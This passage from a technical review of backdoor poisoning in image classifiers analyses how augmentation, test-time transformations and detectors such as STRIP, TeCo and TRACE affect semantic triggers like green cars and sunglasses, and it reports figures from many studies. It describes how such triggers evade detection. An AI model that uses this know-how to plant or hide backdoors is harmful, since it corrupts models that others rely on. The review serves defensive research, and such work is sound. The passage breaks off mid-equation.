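The table applies this account to four triggers at a 5% poisoning rate, with two strengths of hue jitter for the green car. The figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Augmentation and trigger | Share surviving (k) | Effective rate | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hue jitter, green car | about 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Hue jitter over all colours, green car | 0.22 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
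| Greyscale for one picture in five, red scarf | 0.8 | 4% | 1% |
| Left-right flips, sunglasses | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Cutout, small sticker | 0.66 to 0.83 | 3.3% to 4.1% | 0.9% to 1.7% |

Hue is a position on a colour wheel of 360 degrees, with pure green at 120. If people call everything from 80 to 160 degrees green, a random shift of up to 36 degrees leaves a pure green car green. The model then learns several shades of green, and the backdoor should work more reliably under coloured light. A shift of up to 180 degrees leaves the car green only 22% of the time. It also turns 22% of red and blue cars green while they keep their correct labels, so it should weaken the backdoor much more than the fall in the effective rate alone would. Black, white and grey cars barely change because they have almost no hue.

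Greyscale removes the scarf's colour but keeps its outline. If nobody else in the training set wears a scarf, the outline alone identifies the trigger, so k is really 1. The backdoor may then respond to scarves of any colour. If many people wear scarves and only the red ones have the false label, a grey scarf no longer identifies the poisoned pictures, so the figure of 0.8 applies. Black and white accessories like those in Herath's experiment would still look different in greyscale.

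Flips should do almost nothing to a sunglasses trigger, because sunglasses look nearly the same in a mirror. This pairing of augmentation and trigger is the closest to a real test. Wenger and colleagues trained with flips, rotations and shifts, and their sunglasses trigger still worked 94% to 100% of the time. But they didn't report results for the same models trained without augmentation, so the effect of the flips is unknown.

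The cutout figures assume a 20-pixel sticker in the middle of a 224-pixel image and a 112-pixel blank square centred at random. The square hides the whole sticker 17% of the time and misses it 66% of the time. Cutout should therefore weaken the backdoor only slightly, and the model may learn to recognize partly hidden stickers.

The best evidence that augmentation can strengthen a semantic trigger comes from Xue's PTB experiment, in which transforming the poisoned pictures made real glasses a far more effective trigger in difficult scenes. In that experiment, the attacker chose the transformations and applied them only to poisoned pictures. A model owner's augmentation also changes the clean pictures and may not suit the trigger.

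### One corner or four

Tsipras and colleagues found that the same flips and crops defeated one version of a patch but strengthened another. They poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with a black-and-white pattern three pixels wide and left the correct label on each one.

If a poisoned picture of a frog is correctly labeled, a model can classify it from the frog itself, so training does little to teach it the trigger. Attacks that only stamped the pattern on pictures from the target class mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The revised attack therefore alters each picture slightly before stamping it, so that people still see a frog but the model has difficulty recognizing it. The pattern is then the easiest clue to the label.

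The paper compares a trigger pattern in one corner of the image with a version with mirrored copies in all four corners. Without augmentation, the two worked about equally well. With random left-right flips and crops of two pixels, the one-corner trigger became "essentially ineffective", while the four-corner trigger worked better than it had without augmentation. The paper shows this in a graph for the target class "frog" and gives no exact rates.

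The difference in survival comes from how crops and flips move the pattern. If the crops can shift a picture by up to two pixels in any direction, only nine of the 25 possible shifts keep the whole corner pattern in view. A flip moves the pattern to the opposite side half the time. Therefore, 18% of the augmented pictures show the complete pattern on its original side, and 2% show it exactly where the attacker puts it at test time. With four copies, one in each corner, a flip leaves the trigger unchanged, and any shift that cuts into one corner leaves the opposite corner whole.

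The four-corner trigger survives augmentation, but that alone doesn't explain why it worked better with it. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that augmentation makes the whole task harder, since the model must also classify the altered pictures correctly, and so encourages it to rely on the trigger. One of their measurements is consistent with this. When they removed the trigger from poisoned training pictures, the model's loss on those pictures stayed high throughout training, so it had learned to recognize them mainly by the trigger. But they don't report this loss both with and without augmentation, which would test the conjecture more directly.

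Because the labels were correct, the lost triggers caused no label noise in this experiment. Augmentation affected the backdoor only by changing the effective rate and the difficulty of the task.

Augmentation doesn't defeat every patch placed in a single corner. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) stamped a patch five pixels wide in the lower right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures and trained with flips, shifts of up to four pixels and slight rotations. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with false labels and a poisoning rate of 10%, and 99.6% of the time with correct labels and half of the target class poisoned. Their patch covered nearly three times as many pixels as the earlier one, which may be why enough of it survived the augmentation.

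Among semantic triggers, a striped wall on all sides of a car resembles the four-corner trigger, since some of it survives any small crop or flip. A badge on one lapel is more like the one-corner trigger, though it is usually far enough from the edge to survive a crop of a few pixels.

### CutMix and mixup

Flips and crops change one picture at a time. CutMix combines two, in these steps:

1. The program picks two training pictures at random, say a truck and a deer.
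2. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1, for example 0.75.
3. It places a rectangle at a random position, with an area of 1 − λ, here a quarter of the picture.
4. It replaces that part of the truck picture with the same part of the deer picture.
5. It labels the result 75% truck and 25% deer.

If M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, the new picture and label are

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_1 + (1-M)\odot x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2,$$

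where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Mixup also starts with two pictures and a number λ, but it blends them all over, like a double exposure:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda) x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2.$$

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested both on a four-pixel-wide patch in CIFAR-10. An overlapping team repeated and extended the work in *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021). Both studies stamped the patch on pictures of the target class and left the labels correct. They then counted how often the patch made the model assign pictures from one other class to the target class.

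| Training | Whole class patched, 2020 | Whole class patched, 2021 | Tenth of class patched, 2020 | Tenth of class patched, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

CutMix greatly reduced attack success in every case. Mixup reduced it when the attacker had patched a tenth of the class, but not when the attacker had patched the whole class. The 2021 figures are more reliable because they average 20 runs with different pairs of classes, compared with four runs in 2020. The same group ran both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

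Mixup doesn't disturb the link between patch and label when every picture of the target class has the patch and no other picture does. A mixed picture that is 30% target class shows the patch at 30% strength and has a label that is 30% target. The strength of the patch predicts the label perfectly, so the model can fit the labels without learning anything else about the class. If only a tenth of the class has the patch, the model must also learn what the other nine tenths look like.

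CutMix breaks this link because a small patch usually either stays whole or disappears. If we ignore the edges of the picture and assume that the second picture comes from another class, the patch is visible in half of the mixed pictures. When it is visible, the target class gets two thirds of the label on average, but the share can range from almost none to almost all. When it is hidden, the target class still gets one third on average. The model can therefore predict the label better from how much of the truck is visible than from the patch. Borgnia and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that CutMix often produces mixtures that contain the target class without the patch.

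Clean accuracy supports this account. When every image in the class was patched, accuracy was 85% with ordinary training and with mixup, but 94% with CutMix. The loss of about ten points fits a model that misclassified nearly all unpatched images from one of the ten classes. Tsipras and colleagues saw this failure in their models when they poisoned the whole target class.

In the 2021 study, CutMix also did better than mixup against two more elaborate patch attacks. CutMix reduced the success rate of one from 60% to 10%, while mixup reduced it to 20%. For the other, a version of the label-consistent attack, CutMix reduced the success rate from 65% to 15%, and mixup reduced it to 25%.

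None of these attacks used false labels. If the patched truck were labelled "bird" and CutMix covered the patch, the result would be an ordinary piece of truck labelled partly "bird". The effective rate would fall as before, but label noise would rise. These tables don't show how well CutMix works against attacks with false labels, which are more common.

### Attributes that cover much of the picture

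CutMix probably weakens a backdoor less when the trigger is a large attribute. Suppose a striped wall fills three quarters of a picture. A rectangle that replaces a quarter of the picture can hide at most a third of the wall. On average, the share of the wall still visible is about λ, which is also that picture's share of the label. The amount of trigger and the amount of target label therefore rise and fall together, much as they do for the patch under mixup. Training on partial views may even teach the model to respond to a small piece of wall.

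Borgnia and colleagues provide indirect support from a different kind of poisoning attack, Witches' Brew, which uses no trigger. It makes faint changes across whole training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen test picture. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with ordinary flips and crops, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. Mixup thus defended better than CutMix, the reverse of the result for small patches, as one would expect if replacing a rectangle can't remove changes that cover the whole picture. But when the attackers prepared their pictures with the augmentation in mind, CutMix defended better: the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 72% for mixup. Each rate comes from 20 runs, so only the first difference between CutMix and mixup is fairly large compared with chance variation.

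A mouth covers so little of a face that a rectangle placed over the image could hide a smile about as easily as it could hide a patch trigger, but it could hide a car's paint only by covering the car. If CutMix covers most of a green car labelled "bird", the visible part of the original image is mainly street and sky, with a partly false label. Hue jitter leaves the car in view and changes only its colour, so the model trains on a car without its trigger that is still labelled "bird". CutMix should therefore do less harm to the model's recognition of cars than hue jitter. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for a semantic backdoor.

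### Using augmentation to replace false labels

Augmentation can also help correct the labels of poisoned pictures. Pal and colleagues tried this with self-training, in which a first model, the teacher, assigns labels to pictures and a second model learns from those labels. Self-training discards the attacker's labels, but the teacher has learned the backdoor too, so it gives triggered pictures the target label again. In their tests on partly poisoned data, self-training without strong augmentation left the patch's success rate between 91% and 100%.

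To find a transformation that would hide the trigger from the teacher, researchers tested rotation, noise, flips, crops, greyscale, colour jitter, blur, cutout and several combinations on triggered pictures from the test set. Results varied widely between attacks and augmentations, and no single augmentation defeated all the backdoors. The most promising combination cropped out half of the picture and turned it upside down, but it also reduced the teacher's clean accuracy to about 20%, which would make it useless as ordinary preprocessing.

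Self-training can work with such a bad teacher because it uses only the most confident labels at first and retrains over several rounds. Pal and colleagues used the altered pictures only with the teacher. They then trained the second model on the original pictures, including the trigger, with the teacher's new labels. Each poisoned picture with a correct new label became a counterexample to the backdoor.

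| Attack and data | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch, 10% of unlabelled pictures poisoned | 100% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Coloured patch, 10% of unlabelled pictures poisoned | 100% | 50.9% | 81.5% | 70.4% |
| Grey patch, 1% of unlabelled pictures poisoned | 100% | 2.4% | 81.7% | 73.4% |
| Grey patch, larger dataset, 1% of unlabelled pictures poisoned | 100% | 14.4% | 94.3% | 84.8% |

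The method worked much better when few of the unlabelled pictures had the trigger, because the teacher labelled those without augmentation. It lowered clean accuracy by about eight to eleven points in every case.

A trigger patch in the lower right corner is easy to hide this way, since a crop often removes it and turning the picture upside down moves it to the top. Sunglasses in the middle of a face would survive many of the same crops. They would be upside down, but the backdoor might still respond to them, and the teacher would then repeat the attacker's label.

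### Vision transformers and training without labels

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining small local patterns. A vision transformer divides the picture into tiles and learns how they relate. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a vision transformer trained by contrastive learning on 100 classes of photographs. They pasted a 50-pixel patch onto pictures of the target class, away from the edges, and trained a simple classifier on top of the finished network.

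Contrastive learning already depends on heavy augmentation, and the backdoors still worked. When half of the target class had the patch, the success rate averaged 39% over ten classes, ranging from 9% for pickup trucks to 64% for rottweilers. Patching the whole class raised the average to 50%.

The team then added i-CutMix, a form of CutMix for training without labels, to the rottweiler experiment. They report that it brought the success rate "sufficiently low", but they show the result only in a graph, without figures. This agrees with the results for CutMix in convolutional networks, but one target class is a narrow basis for conclusions about vision transformers. Contrastive training also uses no labels, so a view that no longer shows the patch is an ordinary picture of a dog, not a mislabelled one.

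All the experiments on CutMix, mixup, self-training and corner patterns described here used patches or other synthetic patterns. According to the detector study by Zhao and colleagues, most research on backdoors in image classifiers has used digital triggers, which helps explain why none of these experiments tested semantic ones. The more recent *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies training sets that owners have enlarged with pictures from a generative model, but its triggers are also synthetic, in this case invisible patterns. A generator that redraws a photograph might preserve sunglasses more faithfully than a faint pattern, since it is built to reproduce recognizable things, but this too is still a prediction.

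### When the trigger is itself a rotation

The clearest evidence on a natural attribute used as a trigger comes from rotation, which augmentation can imitate. *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) poisoned classifiers with tilted traffic signs and faces, without adding any object or pattern. For instance, a sign tilted by 45 degrees received the label "speed limit 20".

They then trained the models, randomly rotating every picture. The table shows attack success for traffic signs of all classes at a 1% poisoning rate.

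| Random rotation in training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Up to 15° either way | 1.1% | 59.5% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Up to 30° either way | 0.7% | 1.0% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 73.6% |

Random rotation removed the backdoor when the range of rotations included the trigger angle, but not when the trigger angle was outside that range. With a 30-degree trigger and random rotations of up to 45 degrees, clean signs appear at angles from −45 to 45 degrees and poisoned signs from −15 to 75. At 30 degrees, 99 of every 100 pictures are clean signs with correct labels, so the model learns to classify signs at that angle correctly. But between 45 and 75 degrees, every picture is poisoned.

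As expected, the model still had a backdoor at those larger angles. Wu and colleagues tested angles at 5-degree intervals. The range in which the attack succeeded at least half the time had moved from 25–45 degrees to 65–80 degrees, and the success rate at the most effective angle was still about 60%. An owner who tested only the original 30-degree trigger would wrongly conclude that augmentation had removed the backdoor.

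With a 90-degree trigger, the same augmentation spread the poisoned signs over angles from 45 to 135 degrees, where there were almost no clean signs. This slightly weakened the backdoor at its original angle but widened the vulnerable range from 75–110 degrees to 60–135 degrees.

Rotation augmentation that covered the trigger angle worked less well for faces. In one face-recognition model trained with random rotations of up to 45 degrees, a 30-degree trigger succeeded 22.5% of the time, down from 95.3%, and a 45-degree trigger 58.4% of the time. In the classification tests, random rotation through the full circle reduced success to about zero at every trigger angle. Wu and colleagues argue that full rotation usually lowers accuracy on clean images, particularly for traffic signs, because rotating an arrow can change its meaning.

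They also tilted a real stop sign and took 30 photographs at each angle. When 0.05% of the training pictures were poisoned, models trained on digitally rotated pictures, without rotation augmentation, gave the attacker's label to 94% of the photographs at 45 degrees, compared with 90% of the digital pictures. A sign's tilt is a natural attribute, so this is a rare case in which such a backdoor carried over to new photographs with no loss. However, the example photographs share one background, and a tilt is easier to reproduce exactly than a smile or a shade of green.

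Rotation augmentation did little to weaken backdoors in object detectors. A backdoor that made a detector label a bottle tilted by 15 degrees as a person worked 94% of the time after training with rotations of up to 45 degrees, compared with 99% without them. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because augmentation rotates the whole image, whereas the attacker tilts only the bottle, so the detector can still detect the bottle's tilt relative to its surroundings.

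Hue jitter might fail to weaken a backdoor triggered by a green car for the same reason. A shift that turns a red car green also turns a blue sky red, so the model could learn to predict "bird" only when a green car appears in a scene whose other colors are normal. The 22% of clean cars that the jitter turns green would then be less useful as counterexamples than one would expect from their number.

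### When the trigger is a colour shift

*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a slight tint across the whole picture as the trigger, made by adding the same three numbers to the colour values of every pixel. The poisoning rate was 5%.

They then trained models with random changes of up to 30% in hue and saturation. For a trigger defined on a colour scale that separates lightness from the two colour components, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.6% to 91.1%. For triggers defined on five other colour scales, the success rates with augmentation ranged from 81.6% to 96.8%.

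Jiang and colleagues explain that the clean and tinted pictures still had two distinct ranges of colour after the random changes. The same is true of angles when the trigger is a 90-degree rotation and augmentation rotates pictures by up to 45 degrees. Hue and saturation changes also have little effect on brightness, so any part of the trigger that made pictures lighter or darker would have survived. Jiang and colleagues didn't try wider colour changes or random brightness changes during training, either of which might have made the two ranges overlap.

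A tint affects every pixel, including the background, so the model has far more evidence of it than of the paint on one car. We therefore can't assume that the high success rates would hold for a green car, especially one that is small in the picture.

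## Can transforming images at test time disable or reveal the backdoor?

Augmentation alters images during training, but someone who downloads a finished model or pays to use one online can still alter each image before the model classifies it. The defender looks for a transformation T that spoils the trigger but leaves the subject recognizable, so that R_T falls close to zero and clean accuracy hardly changes. The simplest candidate is a left-right flip. A flipped deer is still recognizable as a deer, but a trigger square that was always in the lower right corner during training moves to the lower left.

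### Flipping and shrinking a patch

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested flips and one other transformation on CIFAR-10. The other one shrinks the picture from 32 to 28 pixels and puts it at a random position on a black background of the original size. They tried both on a black-and-white square three pixels wide, on the same square at 20% opacity, and on a symmetrical pattern taken from the clean-label attack that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry describe in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. These are the results for VGG-19, a standard convolutional network:

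| Trigger | Clean accuracy, unaltered | ASR, unaltered | Clean accuracy, flipped | ASR, flipped | Clean accuracy, shrunk | ASR, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque square | 91.9% | 100% | 91.0% | 1.1% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Faint square | 91.5% | 100% | 91.1% | 0.9% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Symmetrical pattern | 91.3% | 95.6% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 87.5% | 3.7% |

Flipping the images disabled both square triggers and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It had no effect on the symmetrical pattern, which looks the same when flipped. Shrinking the images disabled all three triggers but lowered clean accuracy by three to four points. Results were similar on a second network, ResNet-34.

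Shrinking the picture disables the backdoor mainly by moving the square. A 28-pixel picture fits on a 32-pixel background in 25 positions, and only one of them leaves the square, now slightly smaller, in its old corner. Shrinking the picture by only two pixels leaves nine positions, and the opaque square still triggered the backdoor 22.7% of the time. These shifts affect the classifier's accuracy less than they affect the backdoor because the researchers shifted the training pictures by up to four pixels before stamping the square on them.

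Whether the flip works also depends on this order of steps. A flip at test time would probably do little if the owner trains with random flips after the attacker has added the patch, as both Wang and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues did in their experiments.

### The attacker's reply

An attacker who expects this defence can train the backdoor to withstand it. Li and colleagues randomly flipped the poisoned pictures and shrank them by up to four pixels before training. The opaque square then succeeded 100% of the time on both networks, whether they left the test pictures unchanged, flipped them, or shrank them by two or four pixels. For this test, they also transformed the clean training pictures, because otherwise the model might have learned to treat the black border left by shrinking as a trigger. Shrinking a test picture could then have activated the backdoor by itself, making the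 backdoor seem to survive the defence.

The extra variety weakens the attack when few pictures are poisoned. With VGG-19, the success rate of the symmetrical pattern, which the researchers put on far fewer pictures, fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on unaltered test images.

The defender can respond by shrinking the pictures further. The attack's success rate fell sharply again once the test pictures shrank by more than the four pixels used in training. But shrinking by four pixels had already lowered the classifier's accuracy by several points, and Li and colleagues don't report how much accuracy it loses when the pictures shrink further.

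### A dog and its collar

Flipping works against a fixed patch because the model recognizes a deer in many positions but the patch in only one. A semantic trigger usually stays recognizable after any change mild enough to leave the main object recognizable. Suppose the trigger is a collar, and the poisoned training images show collars on dogs of many sizes, facing both ways. Flipping or slightly shrinking a test image changes the dog and collar together, and both still resemble those in the training images.

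The face-forgery experiment by Han and colleagues fits this argument, since rotating images by 10 degrees nearly disabled a corner-square trigger while leaving a smile trigger unharmed. But the argument applies only when the training pictures are varied. Green glasses pasted on as copies of one photograph lost most of their advantage after being printed and photographed again, even though they were still clearly recognizable as glasses.

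A transformation can also disable the backdoor when the model recognizes the trigger and the subject by different properties. For example, a blur may hide an earring but leave the face recognizable. If the trigger is a traffic sign's tilt, software that straightens every sign removes it.

Changing the colours of test images is probably a defender's best option. When Li and colleagues randomly shifted the hue of CIFAR-10 test pictures by up to 144 degrees, the clean accuracy of ResNet-34 fell from 94.1% to 88.5%. Their square trigger still worked every time, as one would expect, because black and white have no hue to change. A green car would usually change colour. If green covers hues within 40 degrees of pure green, as in the hue-jitter example, a random shift of up to 144 degrees would leave the car green only 28% of the time. A fixed shift of 180 degrees would turn it magenta, and converting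 every picture to greyscale would remove the green altogether. These defences should weaken a green-car backdoor with a modest loss of accuracy, unless the owner trained the model with equally wide hue changes. However, they are still untested, and accuracy could fall more for frogs than for cars, which an average over ten classes would not show.

### Blur, compression and noise

Blur, compression and noise don't move anything in the image, so they are a poor defence even against a patch. Li and colleagues added random noise to test images and measured how often the opaque square still triggered the backdoor, along with ResNet-34's clean accuracy. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

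| Noise strength | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 58.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 100% |

The noise severely reduced the classifier's accuracy at levels that did not weaken the backdoor. A model that called every noisy picture a deer, the target label, would also score 100% in the last column, but its clean accuracy would be only 10%. This classifier's clean accuracy was higher, so at least part of the backdoor's success was due to the square.

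Two studies tested object triggers under distortions meant to imitate bad cameras and poor connections. Wenger and colleagues applied blur filters up to 40 pixels wide, heavy compression, and noise with a strength of up to 60 to photographs of every accessory except the earrings. The sunglasses and bandana still activated the backdoor after the model had lost its ability to recognize clean faces, while some of the smaller objects became less effective as that ability declined. Neither result helps a defender much, because distortion strong enough to disable the backdoor also prevents the model from recognizing people reliably.

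High attack success on badly blurred faces doesn't prove that the model still detects the sunglasses. An unpoisoned model would assign the target label only about 10% of the time on average, so a much higher rate must come from the poisoning. But a poisoned model might also predict the target person whenever a face is unclear, with or without sunglasses. Counting how many blurred faces without a trigger received the target label would distinguish the two explanations, but the study reports only how many were classified correctly.

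Wang and colleagues repeated the three distortions on their dog classifier, with a poisoning rate of 10% and somewhat milder settings (filters up to 19 pixels wide and noise up to 28). The generated red flower kept the highest success rate overall. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, and strong blur disabled some of the visible ones. Wang and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model. After distortion, the maps still centred on the flower but had moved away from the grid patch and the semi-transparent stamp.

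This shows that the flower trigger survives distortion better than most synthetic triggers. We can't tell whether it still works once the classifier no longer recognises the dog, because the researchers don't report clean accuracy on the distorted pictures. Neither study tested flipping or shrinking as a defence against object triggers, so the main prediction of the collar argument hasn't been tested directly in an ordinary classifier.

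### Retraining the model as well

A defender who can modify the model can also combine test-time transformations with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) first fine-tunes the backdoored model for a few rounds on clean pictures altered by one set of transformations, to weaken its response to the trigger. It then alters every incoming picture with another set, to disrupt the trigger itself.

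Qiu and colleagues tested 71 transformations and kept six. They report that the combination greatly reduced the success of eight attacks on small photographs, traffic signs and faces, and outperformed five earlier defences, including flipping and shrinking. The eight attacks used squares, watermarks and faint perturbations. Qiu and colleagues excluded semantic triggers, such as glasses and green cars, from the defence's scope because they consider them fundamentally different. The selection method finds transformations that work on known kinds of attack, so there is no reason to assume that the same six would work against a green-car trigger.

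The nearest evidence for objects comes from a related defence, fine-pruning, which removes some of the model's neurons and then fine-tunes what is left. Wang and colleagues applied it to their dog classifiers at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | 99.57% | 6.14% | 86.93% | 82.13% |
| Generated red flower | 95.65% | 18.39% | 89.20% | 80.67% |
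| Generated harness | 89.69% | 26.46% | 90.13% | 79.47% |

The defence weakened all three backdoors, but it left more of the object backdoors in place and reduced those models' accuracy about twice as much. It's unclear from the table how much of the effect came from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may even weaken the defence. When Li and colleagues tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, they found that a single round of fine-tuning could reactivate a backdoor that the pruning had removed, so they left fine-tuning out.

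### Detection by blending

A transformation can reveal a trigger when the predicted label should change but doesn't. The detector STRIP uses this idea. It blends the incoming picture with several random clean pictures, one at a time, and classifies each blend. Blending an ordinary face with ten other faces should produce varied, uncertain predictions. If a trigger is present and still visible in the blends, the model should keep predicting the target label.

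STRIP measures the variety as entropy. If the model gives class i a probability of $p_i$, the entropy of its answer is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two. STRIP averages the entropy over the mixtures and flags the picture if the average is unusually low.

Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP on their accessories, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly flag 5% of clean pictures. The shares of triggered photographs it caught, with standard deviations over the ten target people, were:

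| Trigger | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 41 ± 24% |
| White tape | 39 ± 17% |
| Bandana | 39 ± 18% |
| Dot stickers | 34 ± 14% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 21 ± 12% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 11 ± 7% |

Even with the easiest object to detect, an attacker would get past STRIP about six times in ten. The researchers explain that a digital patch's distinctive pattern and bright pixels stay visible when two pictures are blended, whereas a real object fades into the other picture. Position may also contribute, since a patch in the corner usually overlaps with plain background, while sunglasses overlap with another person's eyes. The study didn't test a digital patch in the same face models, so it doesn't show how much better STRIP would have done against one.

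The differences between objects suggest a trade-off for the attacker, because a trigger strong enough to work in a poor photograph is also more likely to survive the overlay and be detected. Sunglasses and the bandana withstood blur and noise best, but they were also among the objects that STRIP caught most often. STRIP almost always missed the outline tattoo. The standard deviations are large, so this ranking is only approximate.

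### Overlap inside the network

Activation clustering searches the training set for poisoned pictures without transforming them, but it also assumes that a trigger is distinct from ordinary content. It runs all the pictures with a given label through the model, records how strongly the neurons in a late layer respond, and groups pictures with similar responses. If someone has labelled patched cars "bird", the real birds and the patched cars should fall into separate groups.

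On Wenger's face models, it identified 41% to 54% of the poisoned photographs on average, depending on the object, but it also wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean ones, so a flag was no sign of poisoning. Wenger and colleagues think it failed because real accessories may resemble features that the network already uses for ordinary faces. As evidence, they compared the neurons' responses to faces with and without each object and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.86, where 1 means that the responses rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

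These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because, according to the study, they all come from a model with a sunglasses backdoor. That model still correctly recognizes a face with a bandana or a dot sticker, so high correlations are expected for those objects. The sunglasses, the only real trigger, had the lowest correlation in both layers examined, with 0.60 in the earlier layer and 0.33 in the later one. The study gives no figure for a digital patch, so it is hard to say whether 0.33 is unusually high for a backdoor.

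The poisoning rate may also have contributed to the failure. At 25%, the target person had roughly 140 poisoned photographs and only about 43 clean ones. Defenders often treat the smaller group as the poisoned one, which here would be the clean photographs. That would explain why the method flagged clean photographs more often than poisoned ones. A test at a lower poisoning rate would show how much of the problem is due to overlap.

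In a 2021 conference paper (also posted online in 2025), Raj and colleagues wrote that they knew of no detection method designed for triggers that a person can physically wear. Unlike activation clustering, their method for face recognition searches the trained model for the trigger and needs no photographs that contain it.

### Uneven resistance to corruption

A more elaborate detector compares many distortions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, noticed that clean pictures withstand most kinds of corruption about equally well, while triggered pictures may withstand one kind at full strength and give way to another at once. Their detector, TeCo, works as follows:

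1. It records the label that the model gives the incoming picture.
2. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.
3. For each kind, it notes the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes.
4. It calculates the standard deviation of these 15 numbers and flags the picture if the result is above a threshold.

An invented example with five corruptions shows what the last step measures:

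| Picture | Level at which the label changes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.5 |
| With a fragile patch | 1, 1, 6, 6, 2 | 2.3 |
| With a sturdy object | 5, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 0.5 |

TeCo would detect the patch trigger but not the object trigger. An image with the object keeps its predicted label under much stronger corruption than a clean image does, but this is true for every type of corruption, and TeCo measures only how much this robustness varies between types.

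Real accessories may behave like the last row. In Wenger's tests, sunglasses and the bandana kept working as triggers under blur, compression and noise, while some smaller objects weakened at about the same rate as clean accuracy. Neither pattern would show the unevenness across corruptions that TeCo detects, although the tests covered only three kinds of distortion. A colour attribute might be easier to detect, because a corruption that washes out colour would change the predicted label at low severity, while one that only roughens the outline would not.

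Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. They attribute the unevenness to how attackers train backdoored models, which must learn both to label clean pictures correctly and to give triggered ones the target label, and they argue that existing triggers can hardly avoid it. An attacker who plants a semantic trigger trains the model on the same two goals, so TeCo should work there too if this explanation is right. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks on five datasets and four networks and report clear improvements over earlier detectors, but all seven attacks used synthetic patterns or distortions. Running TeCo on a model with a sunglasses backdoor could settle the question.

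The method is also slow, because a single picture can require 76 classifications (15 times five, plus the original). Abbasi and colleagues note that test-time checks generally take extra time and raise false alarms, and that attackers can evade them with triggers that still work after the image is transformed.

### Detectors since 2025

Recent work has moved away from simple distortions. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, a method for object detectors that keeps the objects and changes what surrounds them. A detector's confidence in an ordinary object rises and falls as the background changes, but its confidence in a trigger object stays almost constant. TRACE therefore puts several backgrounds b behind the picture and scores it by its steadiest object,

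$$\text{score} = \min_i \mathrm{Var}_b\left[\text{confidence in object } i\right].$$

A low score suggests a trigger. In one example, the variance for the trigger was just 0.008.

This approach suits semantic triggers better than flipping does, because it doesn't need to damage the object. However, some harmless objects behave in the same way, and TRACE needs an additional filter to deal with them. The paper calls them "natural backdoor objects", which are uniform, conspicuous objects that the network has become overconfident about without any poisoning. A common object used as a trigger would be especially hard to distinguish from these. The method would also need adapting for classifiers, which give one label to the whole picture and no separate confidence for each object.

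*DetectViT* (2026) saves time by not testing altered copies. One detector it compares, which relies on blurring and similar changes, took up to 4.29 seconds per picture, more than 300 times as long as DetectViT. The method is for vision transformers, which examine a picture through many parallel units called attention heads. A patch tends to draw all the heads to the same spot. Checking for this agreement alone detected three patch attacks almost perfectly, but failed completely on a fourth attack, whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the picture. None of the four triggers was an ordinary object or a natural attribute.

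## Does correctly labelled data that shows the attribute remove the backdoor?

Correctly labelled data can weaken a backdoor triggered by green cars, because other people also photograph green cars and label the pictures "car". Those examples contradict the rule that the attacker wants the model to learn. This rarely happens with a patch backdoor, because other people's photographs don't happen to have the attacker's small square in the corner.

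### Counting green cars

Suppose a training set contains 50 green cars labelled "bird" and 200 labelled "car". Only 20% of the green cars then support the backdoor. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to give all 250 pictures the same probability q of being a bird. Their total loss is

$$-50\ln q - 200\ln(1-q),$$

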